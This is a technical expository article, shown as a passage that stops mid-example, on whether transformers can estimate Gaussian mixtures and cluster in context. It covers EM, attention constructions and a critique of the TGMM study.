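# Can transformers learn mixture models in context? Clustering and unsupervised learning at inference time

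## Mixture models, clustering and in-context learning

A mixture model is a probability distribution for data that come from several sources when nobody has recorded which source produced each observation. In a standard example, men and women differ in average height, and a list of adult heights that omits sex combines the two groups. Statisticians use mixtures to describe populations with subgroups, to approximate irregularly shaped densities, and to cluster data, which means sorting points into groups. *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the first estimator for a mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves) to Karl Pearson in 1894.

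A transformer is the neural network architecture behind current language models. Several research groups have asked whether a transformer with fixed weights can solve a mixture problem by working out the hidden sources from only the unlabelled points in its input. The question draws on research into estimating mixtures and into what transformers can learn from their input.

### The Gaussian mixture and what one may want from it

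Most of the work uses a simple version, a Gaussian mixture with $K$ components that all have unit variance in every direction:

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,I)$$

Here $x$ is a point in $d$ dimensions, $\mu_k$ is the mean of component $k$, and the mixing weight $\pi_k$ is the probability that a point comes from that component. To generate a point, one draws a label $y_i$ that equals $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, then adds standard Gaussian noise $z_i$ to that component's mean, so $x_i=\mu_{y_i}+z_i$. The observer sees $x_i$ but not $y_i$. Difficulty depends largely on the separation, which is the distance between component means in units of the noise's standard deviation. Two clusters barely overlap at a separation of 8, while two equally weighted components merge into a single hump at a separation of 1.

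Learning a mixture model can mean recovering the parameters (the means and weights), the assignments (the hidden label of each point) or just the density $p(x)$. Success on one of these targets does not guarantee success on another. Someone who knows the exact parameters still mislabels some points where clusters overlap. The density can also be exactly right when the parameters look wrong, because splitting one component into two that share its mean and divide its weight leaves $p(x)$ unchanged. Chen, Wu and Fang (2025), in *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms*, train a transformer to output parameters and score it on parameter error, assignment accuracy and log-likelihood, which measures the density. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers versus the EM Algorithm in Multi-class Clustering*, train theirs to output assignments, so a good result in one study may not be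 good by the other's measure.

Any score also has to deal with the fact that component names are arbitrary. Nothing in the data makes one cluster "number 1", and all $K!$ ways of numbering the components describe the same distribution. Suppose the true means are $-4$ and $4$ and an algorithm returns $4$ and $-4$. The answer is perfect, yet an entry-by-entry comparison gives a squared error of 128. Researchers therefore look for the best matching of names before they measure the error:

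$$\min_{\sigma}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\hat\mu_{\sigma(k)}-\mu_k\rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all permutations of the $K$ names. Chen and colleagues choose $\sigma$ from the means and then compare the weights under the same matching; a standard assignment algorithm finds it without trying every permutation. For assignments, He and colleagues take the smallest disagreement over all renamings of the clusters.

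### EM, Lloyd's algorithm and the trouble with starting points

With known labels, estimating the means would be a matter of averaging each group. With known parameters, Bayes' rule would give the probable label of each point. The EM algorithm (expectation-maximisation) starts from a guess at the parameters and alternates between these two easy problems. In iteration $t$ the E-step computes the responsibility $r_{ik}$, the probability that component $k$ produced point $i$ under the current guess:

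$$r_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k^{(t)}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\lVert x_i-\mu_k^{(t)}\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\pi_l^{(t)}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\lVert x_i-\mu_l^{(t)}\rVert^2\big)}$$

The M-step then re-estimates the parameters, with each point counting towards each component in proportion to its responsibility:

$$\pi_k^{(t+1)}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_{ik},\qquad \mu_k^{(t+1)}=\frac{\sum_i r_{ik}\,x_i}{\sum_i r_{ik}}$$

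In a one-dimensional mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians with equal weights and current means of $-1$ and $1$, a point at $0.5$ has responsibilities of about 0.27 and 0.73. It therefore has a weight of about 0.73 in the new estimate of the right-hand mean.

Lloyd's algorithm, the usual procedure for k-means clustering, makes the same alternation with hard decisions:

$$\hat z_i=\arg\min_{k}\lVert x_i-\mu_k\rVert,\qquad \mu_k=\text{the mean of all } x_i \text{ with } \hat z_i=k$$

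The point at $0.5$ is now assigned entirely to the centre at $1$, and mixing weights play no part. He et al. treat Lloyd's algorithm as a special case of EM, which explains their paper's title. They call the centre update the "Expectation Step" and the assignment the "Maximization Step", the reverse of common usage, which can easily confuse readers who move between papers.

Both procedures need a starting guess, and the final answer depends on it. Each EM iteration raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025), but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple example in which two true means are close together and a third is far away, say at 0, 10 and 100. If EM starts with one centre at 5 and the other two at 100, the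 centre at 5 takes responsibility for both nearby clusters, and their average is again 5. The two centres at 100 share the remaining cluster. Each has a responsibility below $e^{-4000}$ for a point at 10, so the M-step leaves it where it is, although moving it would greatly improve the fit.

Jin and colleagues proved their results for the likelihood in the limit of infinitely many points, so more data does not help. For any $K\ge 3$, they constructed well-separated mixtures whose likelihood has a local maximum arbitrarily worse than the global one. They also showed that when EM starts from $K$ randomly chosen data points, a common practice, it ends at a bad solution on some mixtures with probability at least $1-e^{-cK}$, for a fixed constant $c>0$. Finding a good solution on these mixtures by restarting takes exponentially many attempts in $K$.

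For two components the theory is kinder. Several proofs show that EM reaches the truth from a random start, though *Convergence and Optimality of the EM Algorithm Under Multi-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) points out that these results assume known mixing weights and a known identity covariance. With three or more components, positive results had required a start near the truth until Zhou and colleagues found a way round by fitting too many components. If the true mixture has $m$ well-separated components and the fitted one has at least on the order of $m\log m$, a gradient version of EM converges to the truth from random starts with high probability. (The figure matches the number of random draws it takes to hit each of $m$ equally likely clusters at least once.)

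Practitioners usually run EM several times and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, or start it from the output of k-means. EM's strength as a benchmark therefore depends on how it is run. For a transformer, beating EM from one random start is easier than beating the best of twenty runs.

Spectral methods need no starting guess. They average products of coordinates over the whole sample and recover the means and weights from the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix and from a similar decomposition of a three-way array. The spectral algorithm that Chen and colleagues use for comparison cannot handle more components than the data have dimensions, so it cannot fit five clusters in a plane.

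### Tokens and attention

A transformer operates on a list of vectors $h_1,\dots,h_N$, called tokens. In a language model a token stands for a word or a piece of one. In the mixture studies it usually holds one data point, often with extra entries that serve as working space. An attention layer updates every token by adding a weighted sum over all tokens. In softmax attention, the standard kind, the update is

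$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_{ij}\,W_Vh_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big((W_Qh_i)^\top W_Kh_j\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\exp\!\big((W_Qh_i)^\top W_Kh_l\big)}$$

Training sets the three matrices, which turn a token into a query ($W_Q$), a key ($W_K$) and a value ($W_V$). The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over $j$. A layer can run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel and add up their outputs. After each attention layer, a small feed-forward network processes every token separately. A transformer stacks many of these pairs of layers, so it can carry out a procedure with several rounds.

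Linear attention drops the exponentials and the normalisation:

$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big((W_Qh_i)^\top W_Kh_j\big)\,W_Vh_j$$

often with a factor of $1/N$ in front of the sum. Theorists like it because the algebra stays tractable. Language models ordinarily use softmax, and for mixtures the difference matters.

One can see why by expanding the square in the responsibility. The term $\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels, which leaves

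$$r_{ik}=\operatorname{softmax}_k\!\big(\log\pi_k+\mu_k^\top x_i-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2\big)$$

where softmax denotes the same operation as in attention: exponentiate, then divide by the total. The E-step is thus a softmax over inner products. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, worked out what a single softmax head computes when its input contains infinitely many points from a Gaussian mixture whose components share a covariance. For a query $z$ the output is a linear function of $z$ plus a transformed average of the component means, in which mean $k$ has the weight

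$$\alpha_k(z)=\operatorname{softmax}_k\!\big(\log\pi_k+\mu_k^\top Uz\big),\qquad U=W_K^\top W_Q$$

If $U$ is the identity, this differs from the responsibility only by the term $-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$, which cancels when all the means have the same length. One head therefore approximates an E-step at the true parameters without being given the means, which enter through the sum over the tokens.

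Linear attention combines the components in the fixed proportions $\pi_k$, whatever the query. Gabet and colleagues show that this limits its performance on denoising, the task of recovering a point from a noisy copy, because a good answer depends on which cluster the point came from. Two softmax heads reproduce the optimal denoiser exactly, while linear attention falls well short of it with any number of heads. The result assumes an idealised infinite input, which separates the effect of the softmax from the sampling error that would arise with a hundred points.

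### In-context learning

In-context learning is adaptation to a task from the input alone, with the model's weights fixed. It became famous through language models, which continue a prompt such as "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" with "dog". The mechanism is hard to study in language models because their training text may already contain the task, so Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, used ordinary regression as a controlled setting.

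The input is a sequence $x_1,f(x_1),\dots,x_k,f(x_k),x_{\text{query}}$, and the model must predict $f(x_{\text{query}})$. In the basic experiment, $f$ is a linear function, $f(x)=w^\top x$, in 20 dimensions. The model was a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters, trained from scratch with a new random $w$ for every sequence, so memorising any single function would not help. This is meta-training, in which a model trains on many generated tasks so that it can solve a new one from its input. On functions absent from training, its error came close to that of least squares, the optimal method here. The normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorisation cannot explain these errors, because the best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have given an error of about 0.2.

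A few months later von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a mechanism. Put each pair into one token $(x_i,y_i)$, and consider fitting a linear model $y=Wx$ by gradient descent on the squared error. One step of size $\eta$ from $W=0$ gives $W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_ix_i^\top$, and hence the prediction

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,\big(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}\big)$$

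This is linear attention, with $x_{\text{query}}$ as the query, the $x_i$ as keys and the $y_i$ as values. A single layer can therefore perform one step of gradient descent on data in its input.

In clustering, the input is just $x_1,\dots,x_N$, without the $y_i$, so the prompt contains no examples of correct answers. Garg and colleagues reserve the term "in-context learning" for input-output pairs and mention that others use it for any learning from a prompt. The mixture problem is in-context learning only in this wider sense. Chen and colleagues say the model must learn an estimation algorithm here instead of a prediction algorithm.

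### Two senses of "unsupervised"

In this literature, "unsupervised" can mean either that the input at inference contains no labels or that training uses none. Most of the models in these studies are unsupervised only in the first sense. They receive unlabeled points at inference, but their training used the correct answers.

Chen and colleagues draw the parameters of a mixture at random, generate points from it, and penalise the distance between the transformer's output and those parameters. He and colleagues train with the true cluster labels and describe this stage as supervised pre-training. Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion (2025), in *Attention-based clustering*, note that this training is supervised and train their own model without labels. Their loss is the average squared distance between each point and the layer's output for that point, so it can be computed from the points alone. *Set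 Transformer* (2018) had already described an attention network whose training objective uses no labels. The network takes 100 to 500 points in the plane, drawn from four Gaussians, and returns mixture parameters; its training criterion is the likelihood of the points under those parameters.

How much this matters depends on the application. With synthetic data, the experimenter generated the points and so already knows the labels. Real data with unknown clusters have no labels, so a model that needs them has to be trained on synthetic mixtures in the hope that the real data are similar. Meta-training of either kind also gives the model information that plain EM lacks about typical tasks, such as how far apart the means tend to be. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but reply that their model also works on tasks from outside its training distribution.

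### Four questions to ask of every result

Claims that "transformers can cluster in context" vary a good deal in strength. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Can some setting of the weights carry out the computation?
2. Does training find such weights?
3. What computation does the trained model run?
4. Does the finding hold for language models trained on text?

For regression, the gradient-descent construction of von Oswald and colleagues proves that suitable weights exist, at least for linear attention and one step. This is an expressivity result, so training may still never come near those weights. They note that it is unclear whether optimisation finds a rival construction by Akyürek and co-workers. To test their own, they trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks and found that its weights matched the hand-built ones, up to a rescaling that does not affect the output.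 For mixtures, Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate EM but acknowledge that the training dynamics remain unexplored.

Good performance does not show which algorithm a transformer uses either. The transformer of Garg and colleagues matches the error of least squares, but so would gradient descent started from zero and run to convergence, because it gives exactly the same predictions as the minimum-norm least-squares solution. Telling candidate algorithms apart requires either evidence from inside the model, such as a comparison of weights or a linear probe (a linear map fitted to the internal activations to test whether they encode some quantity), or inputs on which the algorithms give different predictions. The problem is worse for clustering, because almost any sensible method gives the right answer on well-separated clusters.

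The largest extrapolation is from these results to language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the regression studies provide little evidence about language models, because those studies train a transformer on the same family of tasks they later test, whereas a language model learns to predict text. They also compared the published constructions with LLaMA-7B, a language model from early 2023. The constructions require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, but LLaMA-7B's matrices are far denser. When they gave the model the same examples in its prompt and, separately, as data for fine-tuning by gradient descent, its outputs changed in different ways.

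Part of their argument is that a gradient step on a batch of examples doesn't depend on the order of the examples, whereas a language model's predictions change when its examples are reordered. A similar test applies to mixtures. EM sums over the points, so shuffling them has no effect unless the starting guess depends on their order. A language model whose clusters change after a shuffle is therefore not running EM from a starting guess that is independent of order.

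## A transformer trained to estimate Gaussian mixtures

The most direct test of whether training produces a mixture estimator is a study by Chen and colleagues, released in May 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026. Their system, TGMM ("transformer for Gaussian mixture models"), takes a set of unlabelled points and the number of components $K$, and returns $K$ means and $K$ mixing weights in a single pass.

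### From a random mixture to an estimate

To generate a random mixture for each training task, a sampler picks the number of components $K$ from 2, 3, 4 and 5 with equal probability and draws each mean uniformly from the cube $[-5,5]^d$, filtering out means that are too close together. It then draws the mixing weights, a sample size between 64 and 128, and the points.

For a task with $K = 3$ components and 100 points in the plane, TGMM attaches the same 128 numbers to every point. These numbers, called the task embedding, are learned during training and depend only on $K$. A linear layer turns each point and its embedding into a token of width 128, and the 100 tokens then go through the backbone, a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 4 attention heads per layer.

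At the end the network has 100 processed tokens and must produce three means and three weights. It does this by attentive pooling, an operation that comes from *Set Transformer*. The readout for $K=3$ contains three learned query vectors $q_1,q_2,q_3$, which stay the same for every data set. Each query scores all the tokens, and a softmax turns the scores into an average:

$$o_k=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{ik}\,V_oh_i,\qquad a_{ik}=\frac{\exp\!\big((K_oh_i)^\top q_k\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\!\big((K_oh_j)^\top q_k\big)}$$

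Here $h_i$ is the final state of token $i$, and $K_o$ and $V_o$ are learned matrices. The vector $o_k$ has $d+K$ entries. The network averages the first $K$ over the queries to get the mixing weights, and the last $d$ are the estimate of mean $k$.

This formula could carry out an M-step. If token $i$ held the point $x_i$ and the logarithms of its responsibilities, query $k$ could use $\log r_{ik}$ as its score. The attention weight would then be $r_{ik}/\sum_j r_{jk}$, and $o_k$ would contain the new mean of component $k$. A trained model may not use the readout this way, since the architecture doesn't require it.

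All values of $K$ share the backbone, but each has its own readout. The readouts are small, so training a separate transformer for each $K$ would take about four times as many parameters. Assuming the usual GPT-2 proportions, the backbone has about 2.4 million parameters, a quarter of the number in the regression model of Garg and colleagues. TGMM has no readout for $K=6$, so it cannot estimate a six-component mixture without further training, whereas EM works with any $K$. The dimension is also fixed within a training run, so Chen and colleagues need a different model for each of the four dimensions they test (2, 8, 32 and 128).

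Training lasts a million steps with 64 new tasks in each. By the end a model has processed 64 million mixtures.

### The loss and the names of the components

The training targets are the true parameters. For one task, the loss that Chen and colleagues print combines a squared error for the means with a cross-entropy for the weights:

$$\ell=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\hat\mu_k-\mu_k\rVert^2-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\log\hat\pi_k$$

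Taken literally, this would ruin the model. The formula compares the first estimated mean with whichever component the sampler happened to call number 1, and the points contain no information about that. Whatever the data, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional expectation of the target. Since the sampler treats all component numbers alike, every numbering is equally probable given the points, and so

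$$\hat\mu_k^{*}(X)=\mathbb E[\mu_k\mid X]=\mathbb E\Big[\tfrac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mu_j\,\Big|\,X\Big]\quad\text{for every }k.$$

All $K$ estimated means would equal the average of the component means, and every estimated weight would be $1/K$ for the same reason. In the earlier example with true means at $-4$ and $4$, a network that outputs both means exactly has a squared error of 0 when its order matches the sampler's and 128 when it does not, or 64 on average. A network that outputs $0$ for both means always has an error of 32, so gradient descent would favour that output even though it gives neither true mean.

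TGMM's errors on two-component tasks are close to zero, which training on this formula with arbitrary numbering could not achieve. The training procedure must therefore break the symmetry in a way the formula doesn't show. It may match estimated components to true ones before computing the loss, as the evaluation does. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues mention an adjustment for permutation invariance and refer to the training section for it, which suggests matching, but that section gives only the formula above. The procedure could instead number the components by a fixed rule, such as the order of their first coordinates. That would be harder to learn, because when two means have nearly equal first coordinates, a tiny movement can swap their numbers, and the network's output would have to jump.

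Other losses don't require matching estimated components to true ones. *Set Transformer* uses the likelihood, which is the same for every ordering of the components. In *Learning Gaussian Mixture Models via Transformer Measure Flows*, Zimin, Kutakh and colleagues train a transformer to output a probability distribution that places mass $\pi_k$ at the point $\mu_k$. They minimise its Wasserstein distance to the true distribution, which measures how far the mass of one must move to turn it into the other. Renumbering the components doesn't change the output distribution, so it doesn't change the loss.

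### Results against EM and the spectral method

For each $K$, Chen and colleagues averaged the error over 1,280 new tasks of 128 points each. They plotted the results, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

The range of the means determines how hard these tasks are. The squared difference between two independent draws from $[-5,5]$ averages 16.7, so two component means in $d$ dimensions are typically $\sqrt{16.7\,d}$ apart, which is about 5.8 in two dimensions, 12 in eight, 23 in 32 and 46 in 128. In eight or more dimensions, the clusters hardly ever overlap. Most of the difficulty is in finding the clusters, because a method then only has to average the points in each one.

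With two components, all three methods reach almost zero error. As $K$ grows, EM gets trapped in local optima and falls behind the other two, as expected from the results of Jin and colleagues. The spectral method performs about as well as TGMM where it applies, but it doesn't apply to the two-dimensional tasks with three, four or five components. TGMM also does better than EM on those tasks. In clustering accuracy, TGMM is again comparable to the spectral method and better than EM for every $K$ above 2.

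In eight or more dimensions, a classical method that needs no training roughly matches TGMM's accuracy. The accuracy case for TGMM therefore depends mainly on the two-dimensional problems with three to five components. EM is its only competitor there, so the quality of the EM baseline matters.

TGMM does less well on log-likelihood. It is comparable to EM and the spectral method in two and eight dimensions, but falls below both in 32 and 128. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the training objective is the cause, since EM maximises the likelihood, while TGMM's loss is not explicitly connected to it.

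A model can cluster well and still have a poor likelihood. If clusters are far apart and an estimated mean differs from the average of its points by a vector $\delta$, the log-likelihood per point drops by $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/2$. An error of 0.2 in every coordinate lowers it by 0.04 in two dimensions and by 2.56 in 128. Yet with the means 46 apart, errors of that size would rarely cause a point to be assigned to the wrong cluster.

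More surprisingly, TGMM has a lower likelihood than EM even for $K>2$, where EM has the larger parameter error. The two measures penalise different mistakes. Suppose five equally weighted components are all at distance $\Delta$ from each other, and EM places one centre midway between two clusters and two centres in a third. After the best matching, the total squared error is about $1.25\Delta^2$, but the log-likelihood per point drops by only $0.05\Delta^2$. An estimator whose five means are each off by a squared distance of $0.25\Delta^2$ has the same total error, but its log-likelihood drops by $0.125\Delta^2$ per point, two and a half times as much. The results are therefore consistent with EM sometimes making a gross mistake but otherwise being precise, while TGMM finds roughly the right places but is imprecise everywhere. The plots show only averages, so they cannot confirm this, but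 a histogram of errors over the 1,280 tasks probably could.

### How strong was the EM baseline?

Chen and colleagues do not say how they started EM in these comparisons, how many restarts they allowed or when they stopped it. Their pseudocode takes a starting guess as given and runs until convergence.

The number of restarts could change the result considerably. Suppose EM starts from $K$ randomly chosen data points, and the clusters are well separated and equally weighted. The chance that a start contains one point from each cluster is $K!/K^K$. The table gives the chance that at least one start does.

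| Components | 1 start | 20 starts | 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 22% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 9% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 4% | 54% | 98% |

EM can sometimes recover from a start that misses a cluster (with two components it usually does), so these figures understate its chances, though unequal weights lower them. Still, at $K=5$, going from one start to a hundred roughly takes the baseline from nearly always beginning badly to nearly always having a good start among its attempts. The likelihood will normally identify the good one, because merging two distant clusters lowers it so much. The exponential lower bound of Jin and colleagues does not support the case for TGMM much here, since the bound is weak with only five components.

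Restarting EM also takes little compute compared with running a transformer. Processing 128 points with a backbone of 2.4 million parameters takes about 300 million multiplications, while an EM iteration with five components in eight dimensions takes about 10,000. EM could therefore run about 30,000 iterations with the compute of one pass through TGMM, or about 1,800 in 128 dimensions. With equal compute, EM could do dozens of restarts in the worst case and probably more than a thousand in eight dimensions, even without counting the compute used to train TGMM on eight A100 GPUs.

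TGMM and its baselines all receive the true $K$, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But knowing $K$ makes the task easier than most practical clustering, where choosing $K$ is part of the problem. The experiments don't show how TGMM behaves when given the wrong $K$.

TGMM has advance information about typical mixtures that EM lacks, but this helps little in estimating a component's mean when it is already known which points belong to that component. The average of 25 points has a variance of 0.04 in each coordinate, while the prior variance of a mean drawn from $[-5,5]$ is 8.3, so an optimal Bayesian estimate would move the average by only about half a per cent towards the middle of the cube.

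The information helps much more with finding the clusters. In EM's typical failure, two centres share one cluster. In eight dimensions, the probability that a given pair of means drawn from the cube lie within a distance of 3 is below 0.03 per cent, so training on such tasks should teach a network to avoid that arrangement. In two dimensions the probability is up to 28 per cent, and the prior helps much less.

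### Changing the variances and the network

In the first of two further experiments, Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that all components have unit variance and give each component a different standard deviation in each coordinate, between about 0.31 and 1.31. They add outputs to TGMM for these scales and a squared-error term to its loss. The spectral method does not apply directly, so they compare TGMM only with EM, and the trend is the same as before. About three-quarters of the standard deviations are below 1, so the new tasks have more parameters but mostly less noise. We would not learn much from them about elongated clusters that overlap.

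The second experiment replaces the transformer with Mamba2, a recurrent network that reads tokens in order and carries a compressed summary forward. With the same depth and width and roughly the same number of parameters, Mamba2 learns to estimate mixtures but generally does worse than the transformer. It does better when it estimates from all its states, using attentive pooling, than from its last state alone. This makes sense for clustering, where the points have no natural order and a method may need to return to an early point after seeing later ones.

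Performance differs only mildly across networks with 3, 6 and 12 layers and widths of 128, 256 and 512, especially for $K=2$. The larger networks do slightly better, but even the 3-layer network achieves what Chen and colleagues call non-trivial performance.

### Has the model learned an algorithm?

In their view, the training procedure "indeed learns an algorithm instead of overfitting to some training distribution". In earlier research on regression, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues investigated a related hypothesis. Their paper, *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, examined whether transformers implicitly implement standard learning algorithms by encoding a small model in their activations and updating it as examples arrive.

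There is a rival reading. Training minimises the average error over tasks from one distribution, and for squared error the function with the lowest possible average is the posterior mean:

$$f^{*}(X)=\mathbb E[\theta\mid X]=\frac{\int\theta\,p(X\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int p(X\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, with their numbering settled in some way, and $p(\theta)$ is the sampler's distribution. On this reading TGMM is a learned approximation to Bayesian estimation with the sampler as its prior. It beats EM because it solves an easier problem, in which the candidate mixtures come with known probabilities.

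Both readings can be true, since a network might approximate its target, the posterior mean, with computations that resemble EM. But they predict different estimates for data that the sampler would never produce. If every coordinate of every point is increased by 20, EM's estimates also increase by exactly 20, provided its starting point is shifted the same way. Exact Bayesian inference with the training prior would never place a mean outside the cube.

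In reply, Chen and colleagues cite tests that change the task distribution in two ways. In the first, they trained models on at most 32 or 64 points per task and tested them on 128. The error increased only gradually compared with a model trained on up to 128 points. In a separate comparison, with equal sample sizes in training and testing, the error fell as the samples grew from 32 to 64 to 128, which they take as a sign that TGMM learns a statistically meaningful algorithm. This is good evidence that the network uses its data and doesn't simply recall typical mixtures. However, a Bayesian estimator would also improve with more data, and changing the sample size doesn't change the prior over means.

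The second change does alter that prior. In eight dimensions, they perturbed the distribution of the test means with a scale $\sigma_p$ from 0 to 10. They report that the problem becomes much harder as $\sigma_p$ grows but that TGMM still outperforms EM for $K>2$.

This is the better test, but beating EM is a weak criterion for passing it. If the perturbation adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ to each coordinate of each mean, the clusters are much further apart at $\sigma_p=10$, and a method that locates them and averages their points would have no larger error than before. But the mean squared difference between two component means rises from 16.7 to 217 per coordinate, so when EM gets stuck in the same wrong arrangement, the resulting squared error is thirteen times as large.

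An estimator that finds every cluster but clips each coordinate to its training range, $[-5,5]$, would have a squared error of about 47 per coordinate at $\sigma_p=10$. EM with five components and one merged pair would have about 54, averaged over the five means. If EM usually merges at least one pair, which is likely from a single start, the clipped estimator would still have lower error. The reported lead over EM therefore does not rule out the Bayesian reading, even for means far outside the training range. An error that stayed flat as $\sigma_p$ grew would be much stronger evidence for an algorithm, as would estimates that moved with the data when all the points were shifted.

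The likelihood results also count against the strong form of the Bayesian reading. Since the optimal Bayesian estimate of a mean differs from the average of its points by about half a per cent, it would have nearly the same likelihood as a successful run of EM. TGMM falls short of EM's likelihood in 32 and 128 dimensions, even though EM's figures include any failed runs. In high dimensions, then, TGMM is also some way from the Bayesian optimum and approximates it only loosely. In two dimensions, a computer can approximate the posterior mean numerically, so TGMM could be compared with it directly. This would show how close training came to the optimum in the setting where TGMM's advantage over the classical methods matters most.

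None of these results shows what computation the network performs. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, found that the predictions and attention patterns of trained transformers closely matched those of a hand-built solution to a different mixture problem. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison for TGMM. Their proof that a transformer can approximate EM uses a construction in which each iteration takes two layers and the input includes a starting guess close to the truth. Their 3-layer network has room for only one such iteration, and TGMM receives no starting guess, which suggests that it doesn't use this construction.

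## How attention layers can run EM and tensor power iteration

Chen and colleagues accompany their experiments with two expressivity proofs. One shows that a transformer with suitable weights can closely approximate EM, and the other that it can run the central loop of the spectral method. The proofs give the weights explicitly, so one can follow a set of points through the layers by hand.

### Storing the mixture in the tokens

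EM uses both the points and the current parameter estimates, so the tokens have to hold both. In the construction, token $i$ contains the point $x_i$, the logarithms of all $K$ mixing weights, and the mean of one component. The means repeat in order across the tokens, so with $K=3$, tokens 1, 4, 7 and so on hold $\mu_1$, tokens 2, 5, 8 and so on hold $\mu_2$, and the rest hold $\mu_3$.

Token $i$ stores the mean of one component, denoted $c(i)$. The token also contains the squared length $\lVert\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$, an indicator vector $e_{c(i)}$ with a 1 in position $c(i)$ and zeros elsewhere, the constant 1, and some blank entries for intermediate results. Spreading the parameters over the input this way lets attention look them up. The component stored in a token is unrelated to the cluster that the token's point came from.

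Each component must occupy the same number of tokens, so $N$ must be a multiple of $K$. The construction drops up to $K-1$ points to make it one. If a mixture has fewer than the maximum of $d_0$ dimensions or $K_0$ components, the construction fills the unused entries with zeros, so one set of weights can handle all mixtures up to that size.

Each token needs $2d_0+5K_0+2$ entries. With at most five components, that is 31 entries in two dimensions, 91 in 32 dimensions and 283 in 128 dimensions. TGMM's tokens have 128 entries, so they are too small for this layout in its 128-dimensional experiments.

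### The E-step as a lookup over components

As the expansion of the square showed earlier, the responsibility $r_{ik}$ is a softmax over $k$ of the scores

$$s_{ik}=\log\pi_k+x_i^\top\mu_k-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$$

To obtain $s_{ik}$ as an attention score, take

$$q_i=\begin{pmatrix}x_i\\ \log\pi\\ 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad k_j=\begin{pmatrix}\mu_{c(j)}\\ e_{c(j)}\\ -\tfrac12\lVert\mu_{c(j)}\rVert^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad q_i^\top k_j=s_{i,c(j)}$$

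The indicator vector selects the right entry from the list of log weights. The tokens already contain all the needed quantities, so fixed matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can extract them.

The softmax in an attention layer runs over the $N$ tokens, though, and not over the $K$ components. Since $N/K$ tokens hold each mean, the attention weight on any one token that holds $\mu_k$ is

$$\frac{e^{s_{ik}}}{\frac NK\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}=\frac KN\,r_{ik}$$

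If the value of token $j$ is $e_{c(j)}$, the attention weights on the $N/K$ copies of mean $k$ add up to exactly $r_{ik}$ in position $k$ of the head's output. One head thus writes all $K$ responsibilities of $x_i$ into token $i$. Each mean needs the same number of copies because extra copies act like a larger mixing weight. With five tokens and two components, one mean would have three copies and the other two, which would have the same effect as multiplying their mixing weights by 3 and 2.

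Chen and colleagues print both mean terms with reversed signs in their description of this layer. If the mixing weights are equal, those signs would give the highest score to the component farthest from the point. Their later error analysis uses the signs given here.

### The M-step as an average over points

After the attention layer, the feed-forward network computes an approximate logarithm of each responsibility and clears the old parameters from the token. The next attention layer can then use the log-responsibilities as scores, just as TGMM's readout could. Token $j$ should receive the new mean of component $k=c(j)$, so its query is $e_{c(j)}$. The key of token $i$ is the list $(\log r_{i1},\dots,\log r_{iK})$, and its value is $x_i$. The score is therefore $\log r_{ik}$. The softmax divides by the component's total responsibility, so the layer outputs EM's new mean for component $k$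 without a separate division step.

A second head in the same layer has queries and keys equal to zero, so all its scores are equal. It therefore averages the responsibilities over the $N$ tokens, which gives the new mixing weights. The feed-forward network takes the logarithms of these weights, squares the coordinates of the new mean to get $\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$, and erases the responsibilities. The tokens are back in their original format with updated parameters, and another copy of the two layers performs the next iteration.

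The feed-forward networks need to compute only two nonlinear functions, the logarithm and the square. Their units have the form $\max(u,0)$, so they approximate each curve with straight segments. For the logarithm, a segment can span a factor of about 1.33 in $r$ before its error exceeds 0.01. Covering responsibilities from one in a million to 1 therefore takes about 50 segments, or roughly 50 units per component.

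### Four points, worked through

In a small example, the points are $-2.2$, $-1.8$, $1.9$ and $2.1$, and the starting means are $-1$ and $1$, with equal weights and unit variance. Tokens 1 and 3 hold the mean $-1$, and tokens 2 and 4 hold the mean $1$.

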